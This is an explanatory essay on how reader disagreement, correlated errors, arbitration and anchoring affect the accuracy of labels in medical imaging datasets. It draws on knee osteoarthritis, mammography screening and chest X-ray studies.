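Test labels also affect studies of whether a model helps people. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) asked students to look for osteoarthritis on knee X-rays, then scored the same answers against two sets of expert grades.

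Both sets used the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, which grades the disease by two main signs: bony spurs called osteophytes, and narrowing of the gap between the bones. *Association between alcohol consumption and osteoarthritis prevalence in Korea* gives the criteria:

| Grade | Osteophytes | Joint space | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Normal | None |
| 1 | Possible | Doubtful narrowing | None |
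| 2 | Definite | Possible narrowing | None |
| 3 | Moderate | Definite narrowing | Some hardening of the bone, possible deformity |
| 4 | Large | Marked narrowing | Severe hardening, definite deformity |

Researchers usually count grade 2 and above as osteoarthritis. Grade 1 means the reader is unsure, so a small difference in threshold can move a knee into or out of grade 1.

The 51 participants were Hungarian high-school students with no medical training. Each labelled 50 knee X-rays in two sessions, one with a model's help and one without, at least 28 days apart and in random order. In the session with help, the students answered first, then saw the model's answer and a heat map, and could change their answers. The model had been trained on labels from the same public repository as the X-rays. Baltay and colleagues chose images so that the model agreed with the repository's labels on only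 35 of the 50. Those labels put 25 knees at grade 0, 25 at grade 2 or above, and none at grade 1.

Against these labels, the model's help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, a statistically significant gain.

A new panel of one radiologist and two doctors still training in radiology then graded the images without seeing the repository's labels or one another's grades. When they disagreed about whether a knee had osteoarthritis, they discussed the image. The panel put 23 of the 50 knees at grade 1. On the other 27, the students scored 78.4% without the model and 80.8% with it. The gain was not significant in the main analysis, though two secondary tests showed a small benefit. Both scores are close to the 77.8% a student would have got by answering yes every time, because 21 of the 27 knees had osteoarthritis.

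The fall in the gain from 4.9 to 2.4 percentage points could be due to different labels or different images, and further analyses separate these two causes. The odds ratio is the odds of a correct answer with the model's help divided by the odds without it, so a ratio of 1 means no benefit.

| Labels | Images scored | Odds ratio | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | All 50 | 1.23 | Yes |
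| Repository | The 27 the panel found clear | 1.14 | No |
| Repository | The 23 the panel put at grade 1 | 1.37 | Yes |
| Panel | The 27 it found clear | 1.16 | No |
| Panel, grade 1 counted as healthy | All 50 | 1.02 | No |
| Panel, grade 1 counted as osteoarthritis | All 50 | 1.11 | No |

On the 27 clear images, the benefit was about the same whichever labels were used, so the headline result changed mainly because 23 images dropped out. The last two rows test relabelling more fairly because they keep every image, and the benefit shrinks in both. It almost disappears if grade 1 counts as healthy, but in the other row it is 1.11, not far from the original 1.23.

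Most of the original benefit came from 23 images of knees that the panel could not classify. On these, seeing the model's answer led students to change 116 wrong answers to right and 26 right answers to wrong, by the repository's labels. The model was therefore moving students towards the repository's labels on doubtful knees. The evidence does not support the idea that the model had learned the repository's errors. It matched the repository less often where the panel disagreed with the repository (17 of 28 images) than on the other images (18 of 22). But the experiment could not properly test for shared errors, because Baltay and colleagues chose the images and so determined which mistakes the model made.

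Other conclusions changed with the labels too. Dropping the 23 doubtful images lowered the share of answers in which students went along with a wrong model from 15.6% to 11.4%, and relabelling five of the remaining knees lowered it to 7.8%. More extraverted students were less accurate by the repository's labels, but this association disappeared under the panel's. Baltay and colleagues sensibly treat this as a warning about small studies, not as a finding about personality.

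### Which knee grades were better?

The panel is not clearly a better standard than the repository. Before discussion, agreement among its members was low (kappa 0.181 on the five-grade scale), though 84% of their grades were within one grade of each other. Some images with the same set of initial grades received different final grades.

The panel moved five knees from grade 0 to grade 2 or above and none the other way. Its members also gave higher grades on average, 1.43 against 1.22. The repository may have missed disease, but Baltay and colleagues cannot rule out that the panel simply had a lower threshold. The choice of images also exaggerated the disagreement. None of the knees had started at grade 1, so every grade 1 from the panel counted as a change.

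The repository's grades probably came from several readers, too. Chen (2018), in *Knee Osteoarthritis Severity Grading Dataset*, says that the images come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study that followed people with knee osteoarthritis or at high risk of it. The Initiative has grades from its clinics and from a central reading at Boston University, and Chen does not say which the repository used. An earlier machine-learning study, *Automatic Detection of Knee Joints and Quantification of Knee Osteoarthritis Severity* (2017), used the Boston grades, so they are the more likely source.

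*Bone shape mediates the relationship between sex and incident knee osteoarthritis* (Wise, Niu and colleagues, 2018) reports that two experienced readers in Boston graded the films and an expert panel settled disagreements. When the readers disagreed about whether a knee had osteoarthritis, at least two of the three panel members had to agree, according to *H1-antihistamines are associated with lower prevalence of radiographic knee osteoarthritis*. If the repository used these grades, the experiment compared one group of readers with another, so it cannot show what happens when a panel replaces a single reader.

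Wise and colleagues report a kappa of 0.7 for the Boston grades, much higher than the new panel's 0.181. The figures are not directly comparable because the two groups graded different mixtures of knees. The Boston readers also graded X-rays from five visits together, whereas the new panel graded single images, and a doubtful spur is easier to judge when later X-rays show whether it grew.

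## What two readers can and cannot cancel

Averaging two readers' scores for the same scan cancels errors in opposite directions but not errors in the same direction. Splitting a reader's error into its four parts makes it possible to calculate how much of it a second reader removes.

### Averaging two scores

In a hypothetical example, readers score breast density from 0 to 100, and each score is the truth plus shared error, reader offset, reader-by-case error and occasion error. The shared error makes every reader score 5 points too high, while the other three errors average zero across all the readers who might do the job. Their variances, or average squared distances from the mean, are 100 for reader offset, 36 for reader-by-case error and 64 for occasion error. If these three errors are unrelated, their variances add up to 200. Individual scores therefore have a typical spread of 14.1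 points, the square root of 200, around a value 5 points above the truth.

When k independently drawn readers each read the scan once:

variance of the average = (offset variance + reader-by-case variance + occasion variance) / k

| Readings of each scan | Variance | Spread | Shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader, once | 200 | 14.1 | +5 |
| One reader, twice | 100 + 36 + 64/2 = 168 | 13.0 | +5 |
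| Two readers, once each | 200/2 = 100 | 10.0 | +5 |
| Five readers, once each | 200/5 = 40 | 6.3 | +5 |

A second reading by the same reader halves only the occasion error. More rereading would not bring the spread below 11.7 points, because the reader's own bias stays the same. Using a hundred different readers would reduce the spread to 1.4 points, but their average would still be 5 points too high.

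The readers also have to be independent. If two colleagues trained in the same department and both learned to score high, averaging their scores does not remove that bias.

### Fixed pairs and rotating readers

Suppose the same two readers score a whole dataset, with offsets of +8 and +12. Their offsets average +10 on every scan, and with the shared error, the labels are 15 points too high on average. If the second reader's offset had been −12, the two offsets would have nearly cancelled, averaging −2, but only by luck. With an offset variance of 100, about a third of fixed pairs would have an average offset of more than 7 points in either direction.

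A large group of readers does better, even if each scan gets only one reading. Suppose 20 readers each score a random twentieth of the scans. Each label is as unreliable as before, but a model learns the average label of similar scans, and the readers' offsets and reader-by-case errors largely cancel in this average. The last column below gives the spread of the error left in this average when there are very many scans of each kind.

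| Who labels the dataset | Readings per scan | Spread of one scan's label | Spread of the error a model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 1 | 14.1 | 11.7 |
| One reader, reading twice | 2 | 13.0 | 11.7 |
| A fixed pair | 2 | 10.0 | 8.2 |
| 20 readers, random shares | 1 | 14.1 | 2.6 |
| Random pairs from the same 20 | 2 | 10.0 | 2.6 |

The shared +5 must be added to the error in every row. For training, the number of readers and the random assignment can matter more than the number of readings per scan. The 20 readers make half as many readings as the fixed pair and leave less than a third of the error. A second reading from the same group helps only when scans are scarce. For a kind of scan that appears just 20 times, it reduces the spread of the learned error from 4.1 to 3.4 points.

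The benefit depends on how evenly the work is divided. In the Hanoi chest X-ray collection, three of the 17 readers made 95% of the findings, so the group was effectively about three people for abnormal films. By the same calculation, three readers would leave a spread of 6.7 points. Rotation can also be uneven in clinical practice. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, eight radiologists formed all 28 possible pairs, but one pair read 757 mammograms and another read 7,484.

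Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) reached a similar conclusion in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*. They proved that, for a fixed number of labels, labelling many images once is better than labelling fewer images several times, provided the labellers' accuracy is above a threshold. Their experiments on everyday photographs, some with simulated labellers and some with real ones, supported this result.

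The method also estimates how accurate each labeller is when each image has only one label. It trains a model on the raw labels and checks how often each labeller disagrees with the model. It then retrains the model, giving less weight to labels from people who often disagree, and repeats the process. A careless labeller disagrees with the model more often because the model has learned mostly from other people's labels.

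This requires a record of who labelled what, which the Boston chest X-ray collection doesn't provide. Khetan and colleagues also assume that labellers are assigned to images at random and that a labeller's error rates are the same for every image in a class, which rules out reader-by-case error. If one radiologist labelled everything, the method would fail because the model would learn that radiologist's habits and its predictions would rarely differ from the labels.

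Their result also assumes a free and unlimited supply of unlabelled images. A hospital with 300 scans of a rare tumour can't buy more of them, so it can only spend extra money on more readings. *Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?* (2023), a study of software that locates objects in images, is more favourable to repeated labels. It concludes that they may not always bring a significant advantage but could help when the budget is tight. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) treats one label per image as the more practical choice when specialists label medical images, and concentrates on which labeller should get which image.

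Errors cancel less completely when the labels are yes or no. Suppose the 20 readers record only whether a breast is more than 50% dense. A breast with a true density of 40% looks like 45% on average, because of the shared error, and about 36% of readings will put it above 50%. The model learns a score of 0.36 for a breast that every accurate reader would call non-dense. At a cut-off of 0.5, it would still classify this breast correctly, but it would call a breast with a density of 47% dense, because the shared error has moved the boundary from 50% to 45%. The readers' individual errors also pull the scores on both sides of that boundary closer to 0.5.

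Giving each reader a random share of the scans is also a poor way to label a test set, where each scan needs a correct label. A model whose only fault is the shared +5 would appear to have a typical error of 14.1 points, all of it from the labels, when scored against single readings, and 10.0 points when scored against the average of two. Neither test would reveal the +5, because the labels contain it too.

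### When both readers miss the same cancer

Screening readers usually give a yes or a no, so the question is how often both are wrong about the same woman. If two readers each miss 20% of cancers and their misses are unrelated, both will miss 0.20 × 0.20 = 4%. If the misses have a correlation of r, the figure is:

both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

where m is the share that each misses. With a correlation of 0.4, both miss 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 10.4%, more than twice as many.

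Two readers can miss the same cancers without influencing each other. Suppose a fifth of cancers are so faint that any reader misses 71% of them, while the rest are clear enough that any reader misses only 7%. Two readers who never see each other's opinions will still both miss about 10% of all the cancers. Faint cancers remain hard to see even when blinding prevents one reader from copying the other.

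Figures from real screening programmes suggest even stronger correlations. In *Modeling Radiologists' Assessments to Explore Pairing Strategies for Optimized Double Reading*, Gommers, Abbey and colleagues (2024) analysed about 3.2 million examinations from Sweden, England and Norway. They report the average share of cancers that individual readers flagged and the average share that at least one member of a pair flagged. The other columns are calculated from these two shares.

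| Programme | Missed by one reader | Missed by both, if misses were unrelated | Missed by both | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 37.0% | 13.7% | 29.7% | 0.69 |
| England | 21.8% | 4.8% | 17.0% | 0.72 |
| Norway | 29.8% | 8.9% | 18.4% | 0.46 |

The correlations are approximate because they come from averages over readers and pairs of differing ability. The misses include cancers that doctors found between screening rounds, some of which may not have been visible on the mammogram. Gommers and colleagues also didn't know which readers were blinded, and a second reader who sees the first one's verdict may tend to agree with it. The second reader still caught far fewer of the first reader's misses than we would expect if their errors were independent.

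### Three rules for combining two answers

The two readers in the earlier example each miss 20% of cancers, with a correlation of 0.4. Both find 70.4% of the cancers, both miss 10.4%, and they disagree about the remaining 19.2%. If each also calls 5% of healthy people positive, again with a correlation of 0.4, both raise a false alarm for about 2.2% of healthy people, and they disagree about 5.7%. The last column below applies these rates to a dataset of 1,000 scans, 100 of which show disease.

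| Rule | Cancers found | False alarms among the healthy | Wrong labels in 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 80.0% | 5.0% | 65 |
| Either positive | 89.6% | 7.9% | 81 |
| Both positive | 70.4% | 2.2% | 49 |
| Arbitrator right on 80% of disagreements | 85.8% | 3.3% | 44 |
| Arbitrator always right | 89.6% | 2.2% | 30 |

Counting a scan as positive if either reader flags it works like lowering the threshold. That may suit a screening programme, where a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary recall. But using the same rule to label a training set would produce more wrong labels than using one reader, because healthy scans far outnumber diseased ones. Requiring both readers to agree works like raising the threshold. It produces fewer wrong labels overall, but mislabels almost 30% of the diseased scans as healthy.

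Arbitration can improve both figures, but only for scans on which the two readers disagree. These include 19.2% of the cancers. Both readers miss another 10.4%, which the arbitrator never sees, so even a perfect arbitrator can't raise the detection rate above 89.6%. In a programme that screens 10,000 women, 100 of whom have cancer, the arbitrator would have to find about 19 cancers among some 580 disagreements, and about ten other cancers would be passed as normal without reaching the arbitrator.

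Readers can also agree on a false alarm. Gommers and colleagues report that the English programme usually recalls women directly after two positive readings, while the Swedish and Norwegian programmes discuss these cases at a consensus meeting. People at the meeting can catch some of the errors the two readers share if they judge the images differently.

### Choosing who reads with whom

If correlated errors are the problem, it seems natural to pair readers who err differently. For two equally accurate readers whose errors have a correlation of r:

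variance of the average = variance of one reader × (1 + r) / 2

If two readers each have a typical error of 10 points, the typical error of their average depends on r, the correlation between their errors. It is 10 points if r is 1, about 7.1 if r is 0, and zero if r is −1. Readers with opposite biases should therefore make the best pairs.

In a Berkeley doctoral dissertation, *Individual Differences in Visual Perceptual Biases*, Wang (2022) tested this with three tasks. For each task, Wang used half of each person's answers to measure their biases and form pairs, and the other half to test how well the pairs' averaged answers did. Wang paired people whose biases were similar, opposite or uncorrelated, and compared each pairing with 10,000 random ones.

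In the simplest task, 50 people marked where a patch of visual noise had briefly appeared on a screen. Pairs with opposite or uncorrelated biases did better than random pairs, and pairs with similar biases did worse, as the formula predicts. The next task reused the blob-matching data from 13 radiologists and 11 students, and only the uncorrelated pairs did significantly better than random ones. The same was true when 50 people tracked the emotions of a film character whose face and body were blurred out. The reference standard for that task was the consensus of viewers who saw the whole picture.

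Wang suggests that opposite pairs lost their advantage because biases are less stable in complex tasks, so two people who look like opposites in one half of the data may not be opposites in the other. This is plausible, and it would also be a problem for anyone pairing radiologists based on a short test. But finding no significant benefit for opposite pairs does not show that they were worse than uncorrelated ones.

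Wang scored the averaged answers by their correlation with the correct ones. Adding the same amount to every answer leaves a correlation unchanged, so these results concern reader-by-case error and can't show whether averaging cancels offsets. Wang also didn't analyse the radiologists separately and notes that nobody has yet tested the method on real diagnoses.

In a simulation closer to practice, Gommers and colleagues paired actual screening readers in different ways. They counted a woman as positive if either reader flagged her, before any arbitration. Pairing readers with opposite false-alarm rates was no better than random pairing. Pairing readers with similar rates reduced the share of healthy women flagged from 4.74% to 4.50% in Sweden, from 5.76% to 5.51% in England and from 8.30% to 8.03% in Norway.

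This happens because a pair raises a false alarm whenever either reader does, so its rate is the sum of the two readers' rates minus the rate at which both raise one on the same case. Suppose four readers have unrelated false alarms, two with a rate of 2% and two with a rate of 8%. Pairing readers with equal rates gives pair rates of 3.96% and 15.36%, an average of 9.66%. Mixed pairs both have a rate of 9.84%. Pairing similar readers therefore produces slightly fewer false alarms on average, but a woman's chance of one then depends heavily on which pair she gets. Such pairs would also label a dataset by very different standards.

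The same arithmetic applies to cancers, where overlap is harmful. Pairs of readers with similar detection rates flagged 4.4% fewer cancers than random pairs would have in Sweden, 4.7% fewer in England and 2.1% fewer in Norway. Pairing by false-alarm rate had no statistically significant effect on detection, although detection in Sweden fell from 67.95% to 66.81%.

Gommers and colleagues could not have found a benefit from complementary blind spots in these simulations. They gave each reader one general tendency to flag cancers and another to flag healthy women, and gave each mammogram a single level of difficulty for all readers. Their model has no term for a reader who is good at spotting masses but poor at spotting calcium deposits. The results are therefore evidence against pairing readers by overall rates, but they do not show whether pairing readers by which cases each one misreads would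 work. Wang's experiments suggest it might.

### When the better reader does better alone

Averaging two readers can give a less accurate result than using the better reader alone. If one reader's offset is +2 and the other's is +20, their average is +11. When errors vary from scan to scan and are unrelated between readers, a simple average beats the better reader only if the other's typical error is less than 1.73 times as large. If the errors are positively correlated, the readers must be closer in ability for averaging to help. The limit falls to 1.38 times at a correlation of 0.4 and 1.17 times at 0.7.

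Giving the more accurate reader more weight can help. Suppose the two readers' errors are unrelated and typically 10 and 20 points. The simple average has a typical error of 11.2 points, worse than the better reader alone. Giving the better reader 80% of the weight reduces it to 8.9, better than either reader alone. But it is hard to know which reader is better without a trustworthy reference standard, and seniority isn't a safe substitute. In *Collective intelligence increases diagnostic accuracy in a general practice setting*, a study of general practitioners' diagnoses, Blanchard and colleagues (2024) found that counting all opinions equally beat the average doctor, while choosing a diagnosis by seniority reduced accuracy.

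Two readers giving yes-or-no answers can't form a majority when they disagree, so most research on pooling uses three or more. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* (Kurvers, de Zoete and colleagues, 2018) analysed 13 radiologists and chiropractors who had each read 300 X-rays of the lower spine, and 14 who had read MRI scans. It measured accuracy by Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Majorities of three were always more accurate than the average of their members, but they were more accurate than their best member only when the members' indices differed by less than about 0.17 on average. Above that, the best reader was more accurate. To avoid overstating the best reader's accuracy, the study used 70% of the images to identify that person and the other 30% for the comparison.

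Research on mammograms suggests the same. IGB, a Leibniz research institute in Berlin, reported that combining five radiologists' independent assessments, either by majority vote or by requiring a set number of positive votes (a quorum), could outperform even the best of the five. A follow-up study, described in the Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses*, used more than 20,000 breast and skin cancer diagnoses by over 140 doctors and found that this works only if the doctors are similarly accurate. The study found the same limitation for a rule that two readers can use, which is to accept the more confident reader's answer.

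Pooling also makes results depend less on who reads the images. Using 101 radiologists' readings of 155 mammograms, Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2021), in *Pooling decisions decreases variation in response bias and accuracy*, repeatedly compared two randomly chosen readers with each other, then did the same for two separate groups of five voting by majority. The average difference in sensitivity fell from 0.13 between individuals to 0.06 between groups, a 52% reduction when calculated from the unrounded values. This is close to the 55% reduction in spread expected from averaging five independent readers, although a vote is not strictly an average. Thresholds also varied less between groups than between individuals.

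The average threshold, however, stayed the same. Five readers from a profession that calls too many mammograms positive will, as a group, still do so. Kurvers and colleagues warn that pooling can make matters worse when a common bias is large, because the biased majority outvotes the few readers who would have been right. If each reader has a 60% chance of mislabelling a certain kind of scan, and their errors are otherwise unrelated, the majority label is wrong 65% of the time with three readers and 68% with five.

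## What a second reader changes in practice

Breast screening provides the best clinical evidence on second readers, because programmes record each reader's decision before anyone knows which women have cancer. In England, two readers examine every woman's mammograms, and a third reader or a small group arbitrates if they disagree. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018), a study led by Sian Taylor-Phillips of the University of Warwick, compared the first readers' decisions with the final ones for 805,206 women at 33 centres.

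### More cancers, and sometimes fewer recalls

First readers chose to recall 4.76% of the women. Recalling everyone either reader had flagged would have raised the rate to 6.19%, but with arbitration the final rate was 4.08%. The programme found 7,055 cancers, including 627 (8.9%) that only the second reader had flagged. Compared with the first readers' decisions, double reading with arbitration found more cancers and recalled about 5,400 fewer women.

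In the southern Netherlands, 13 radiologists read 99,013 mammograms in blinded pairs, and the programme recalled every woman whom either reader flagged, without arbitration. The second readers found 82 cancers in addition to the first readers' 616, and added 530 false alarms.

| Programme and rule | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Women recalled without a cancer per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| England, first reader's decision | 8.0 | 39.6 |
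| England, two readers with arbitration | 8.8 | 32.1 |
| Netherlands, first reader's decision | 6.2 | 23.4 |
| Netherlands, recall by either reader | 7.0 | 28.7 |

The English comparison slightly understates how many cancers the first readers flagged. If a first reader flagged a cancer and the arbitrators dismissed it, the woman had no further tests, so her cancer is counted in neither row.

If a developer used these recall decisions as labels, arbitrated double reading would reduce both missed cancers and false alarms in England. In the Netherlands, the second reader would catch 82 cancers that the first missed but wrongly label another 530 women positive. The developer can remove most of the false alarms by using follow-up test results as labels instead. The second reader then matters mainly for cancers that would otherwise be labelled normal.

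The invasive cancers that only the second reader flagged were smaller, averaging 14.2 mm across against 16.7 mm for the rest. Second readers alone found 8% of the invasive cancers but 12% of the cases of ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which the abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts. Yee's *Does double reading improve breast cancer screening?* also breaks the cancers down by grade, a measure of how abnormal the cells look. Its figures imply that second readers alone found about a fifth of the low-grade DCIS but only 6% of the highest-grade invasive cancers. A dataset built on single readings would therefore have too few small, low-grade cancers and would label some of them as normal tissue.

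Whether women benefit from having these cancers found is disputed, because some would never have caused harm. Finding them corrects the dataset if the label means "cancer on biopsy", but some of the extra positives may be unhelpful if a model is supposed to pick out dangerous cancers.

*Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*, a smaller Spanish study, reports 148 cancers with double reading and 137 with single reading among 28,636 women. The 11 extra cancers are 7.4% of the total, close to the share in the English study. The difference in detection rates was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to confirm a gain of that size.

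None of the readers in these comparisons were truly working alone. Yee notes that Taylor-Phillips and her team warned that a single reader might not perform like a first reader who is part of a team. Someone labelling a dataset has no colleague to catch mistakes and no patient waiting for the result, so the 8.9% is only a rough guide to what a second annotator would add.

### Cancers that both readers passed

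The English and Dutch counts include a cancer only if a reader flags it and later tests confirm it. If both readers pass a mammogram, the programme records a normal result. The 8.9% is a share of the cancers that at least one reader found, so it excludes any that both missed.

Some missed cancers are found later. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, followed 487,118 Norwegian women for two years after a screening. Two radiologists had read each mammogram independently, and a consensus meeting had discussed any that either radiologist flagged. Of the 3,024 cancers found at that screening, 697 (23%) had been flagged by only one of the two radiologists.

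Doctors diagnosed another 911 cancers, called interval cancers, after the screening and before the next one was due. Both radiologists had passed 735 of them, 117 had been dismissed at the meeting, and further tests had cleared 59. The 735 that both radiologists had passed were 19% of all 3,935 cancers.

Not all of those 735 labels were wrong about the image. Martiniussen and colleagues cite reviews in which 20–25% of interval cancers were visible on the earlier mammogram to radiologists who knew the outcome. If that held here, about 150 to 180 of the 735 cancers were visible, and the others had either not shown up on the mammogram or not yet developed. A developer would count only the visible ones as label errors if the model is meant to report what a mammogram shows, but all 735 if it is meant to predict which women will soon have cancer.

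The consensus meetings also produced some wrong labels. Radiologists at these meetings dismissed 30,242 mammograms, and the women concerned had 2.4 times the odds of an interval cancer compared with women whom both radiologists had passed. Their risk was only about 0.4%, so most of the dismissals were probably right. But a negative label that follows a disagreement is less reliable than a unanimous one, and a dataset that keeps only the final decision doesn't show which labels were disputed.

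Discussion corrected some errors that the two radiologists shared. Both radiologists had flagged the same 14,204 women, and 3,234 of them were cleared after discussion. Only 20 of those cleared went on to have an interval cancer. Arbitrating only the disagreements would have left all 3,234 labelled positive.

AuntMinnieEurope's *Does double reading mammography make sense?* describes a study by Nuala Healy and colleagues of 187,333 screenings at a Dublin centre, where a group of three to five radiologists discussed only the cases on which the two readers disagreed. The readers disagreed about 1.3% of the screenings, and the group referred 40% of those women for further tests, which led to 108 cancer diagnoses, 9.4% of all the cancers found. According to Radiology Business' *More proof that US radiologists must abandon the ‘single-reader paradigm’*, the group discussed 2,565 women, and 12 later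 had cancer at the site originally in question.

For a dataset, the group's decision looks much better than a fixed rule for settling disagreements. Labelling every disagreement positive would have added more than 2,400 false positives, while labelling every one negative would have missed 108 cancers. The group made about 920 unnecessary referrals and missed at least 12 cancers, possibly more because the centre's records of interval cancers were poor. The original readers sometimes sat in the group, so its decision was not independent of the first readings.

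### Changed reports outside screening

In ordinary hospital work, researchers usually measure how often a second radiologist would change the first one's report. Geijer and Geijer reviewed 46 such studies, excluding those that covered only screening, mammography or trainees' reports. The rate of significant discrepancies ranged from 0.4%, when specialists rechecked emergency head CTs, to 22%, when a children's hospital reviewed scans of children referred from elsewhere.

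These rates can understate the number of wrong labels, because many of the studies counted only discrepancies that affected patient care. When American radiologists rechecked 512 CT scans of injured patients, they disagreed with 30% of the reports but changed the care of only 2.3% of the patients. In a French hospital, the first readings of 105 badly injured patients missed 280 of 765 injuries, and only 31 of the 280 were major. Missing a small fracture may not affect the care of someone already in intensive care, but it still puts a wrong label in a dataset of fractures.

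The rates can also overstate the errors, because a changed report shows that two people disagreed but not who was right. Geijer and Geijer point out that in the studies of specialist second readers, the specialist was generally also the reference standard, so every change counted as a correction. In a few studies, some changes could be checked against a separate reference standard. When specialists reinterpreted 4,534 brain and spine scans, their reading was more accurate than the original in 84% of the cases where such a standard was available. At the children's hospital, the figure was 90%. In the remaining 10% to 16% of these cases, the change did not improve the report. Patients with a confirmed diagnosis may not be typical, so these figures may not hold for other patients.

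The review also includes studies that calculated sensitivity and specificity for one reader and for two. For the bowel examinations below, the reference standard was endoscopy, in which doctors look inside the bowel with a camera.

| Examination | Cases | One reader: sensitivity / specificity | Two readers: sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barium enema (an X-ray of the large bowel) | 60 | 68% / 96% | 82% / 91% |
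| Barium enema, larger study | 994 | 76% / 91% | 76% / 86% |
| Small-bowel X-ray for Crohn's disease | 120 | 65% / 90% | 81% / 94% |
| Breast MRI | 1,541 | 80% / 88% | 91% / 81% |
| Chest X-ray for lung cancer | 100 | 33% / 92% | 46% / 87% |

Two readers usually found more disease than one but also raised more false alarms. Based on the figures in the table, a set of 1,000 breast MRI scans with 20 cancers would have about 122 wrong labels with one reader and 188 with two.

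In the lung cancer study, two radiologists also read the films together and agreed on an answer. Sensitivity was 37%, barely above the 33% for one reader, while specificity stayed at 92%. With only 100 films, the difference from independent reading is uncertain, but it suggests that discussion can lead one reader to give up a correct opinion the other doesn't share.

Specialist second readers changed more reports than general radiologists did, possibly because they know the field better. They also often see difficult cases, because hospitals send them patients with cancer or rare conditions, and they may have stricter standards for what a report should include. An American hospital compared reviews of after-hours body CT scans by two sets of its own radiologists. Those whose main work was abdominal imaging found major discrepancies in 4.4% of the scans they reviewed, compared with 2.0% for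 those who did it as a secondary field, so the first readers' measured error rate depended on who checked them.

Some of the changes are real improvements. AuntMinnie's *Second opinions change half of breast imaging results* reports on women who sought a second opinion at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. The specialists identified 35% more cancers and helped the women avoid 25% of the recommended biopsies, which would have had benign results. These women already had a suspicious finding, so the gain would be smaller in a general collection of mammograms.

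Geijer and Geijer conclude that it may be more efficient to have specialists read scans in the first place than to have everything read twice. They cite an estimate that double reading a third of all examinations took up 20–25% of working hours in the Norwegian departments concerned. The same reasoning could apply to labelling, but with an extra risk. If one specialist revises labels from many general radiologists, the dataset comes to follow that specialist's habits. The labels might be more accurate on average, but a model could learn the remaining errors more easily.

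### When the second reader can see the first opinion

A second label is less useful if the first one influenced it. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an opinion or number one has already seen. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, looked for anchoring in the records of 1,119,191 women at 43 English centres. The screening software could hide the first reader's decision behind the word "Entered", and did so for 34.2% of the women.

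When the first reader had recalled a woman, the second reader disagreed in 38.6% of cases if blinded to that decision and in 33.0% if not. Both readers therefore chose recall for about 56 more of every 1,000 such women when the second reader could see the first decision. When the first reader had not recalled a woman, seeing that decision made almost no difference. For women at their first screening, the modelled chance that the second reader would then recall them was 2.33% with blinding and 2.32% without it.

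Second readers seemed to be influenced by a first reader's decision to recall a woman, but not by a decision to pass her. Centres found cancer in 0.88% of women with blinding and 0.86% without it, a difference that could be due to chance, so there was no clear evidence that seeing a colleague's mark helped second readers find more tumours. The final recall rate was 3.96% with blinding and 4.16% without, probably because disagreements go to arbitration, which dismisses many false alarms, whereas two votes for recall usually bypass it.

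The centres chose whether to blind their readers, so other differences between centres could explain part of the result. First readers, who had no earlier opinion to see, also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blinded (5.09% versus 5.35%). Cooper and colleagues repeated the analysis at six centres that used both methods and again found fewer recalls with blinding, which makes it less likely that differences between centres explain the whole result.

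A better-designed comparison comes from the Netherlands, where one screening region switched between blinded and unblinded reading every month. Blinding raised sensitivity from 76% to 83% and the recall rate from 2.8% to 3.3%. In England, blinding was associated with fewer recalls, but the two results are compatible because the Dutch programme had no arbitration and recalled every woman either reader flagged.

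The Dutch result suggests anchoring that the English data did not show. Under the Dutch rule, a second reader who agreed with a recall did not change the outcome. Blinding could raise the recall rate only if second readers recalled more of the women the first reader had judged normal, or if first readers became more cautious. It's plausible that unblinded Dutch readers sometimes deferred to a colleague's normal result. If so, labels from unblinded double reading can repeat the first reader's misses as well as their false alarms.

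Readers also seem to defer more to senior colleagues. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) studied 83,265 examinations at a Scottish centre where second readers began blinded to the first reader's opinion but could choose to see it. The greater the second reader's advantage in experience, the less the two readers tended to agree (correlation −0.395 across 81 pairings).

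Nobody recorded when second readers looked at the first reader's assessment, so de Vries and colleagues could only infer that they did. The researchers found no link between a pair's agreement and its cancer detection rate, but they could easily have missed one because the 712 cancers were spread over 81 pairs. Kappa ranged from 0.21 to 0.96 across the pairs. A kappa of 0.96 between two annotators does not prove that their labels are good, because a junior annotator who copied a senior one would produce the same figure.

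First and second readers differed even when blinded. Of the 3,355 cancers found in the blinded group, second readers alone flagged 289 (8.6%) and first readers alone flagged 129 (3.8%), by subtraction from the figures in Cooper and colleagues. The second readers may have been more skilled, or arbitrators may have sided with them more often. Either way, a reader picked at random from each pair would have missed about 6% of the cancers the pair found, which is probably a fairer estimate of what one more reader of the same standard adds.

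### Checking labels that a language model suggests

Anchoring can affect a dataset even if the readers never see one another's opinions. For REVEAL-CXR, a set of chest films that Wei and colleagues assembled for testing AI models, three radiologists separately reviewed each of 1,000 candidate films. All three saw the same list of findings, which language models had extracted from the film's report. They could choose "Agree all", "Agree mostly" or "Disagree", and add a comment if they did not fully agree.

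The original radiologist's findings can remind a reviewer of something easily overlooked, and ticking a box should take less time than writing out a list. Wei and colleagues believe this method is more efficient than labelling from scratch, and they argue that it should not reduce accuracy because three radiologists verify each film. They did not time the two methods or compare their results.

The radiologists clearly did not accept the suggestions automatically, since most of them did not fully agree with the list on 619 of the 1,000 films. This is weaker evidence that they judged independently on the films where they did agree. A reviewer may strike out a finding that is obviously absent and still fail to notice one that the list omits.

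Such omissions matter more because of how the films were selected. Only the 381 films on which at least two radiologists chose "Agree all" could enter the dataset. A film was dropped if two reviewers noticed that the list left out a nodule, but if two overlooked it, the film could stay with the nodule missing from its label.

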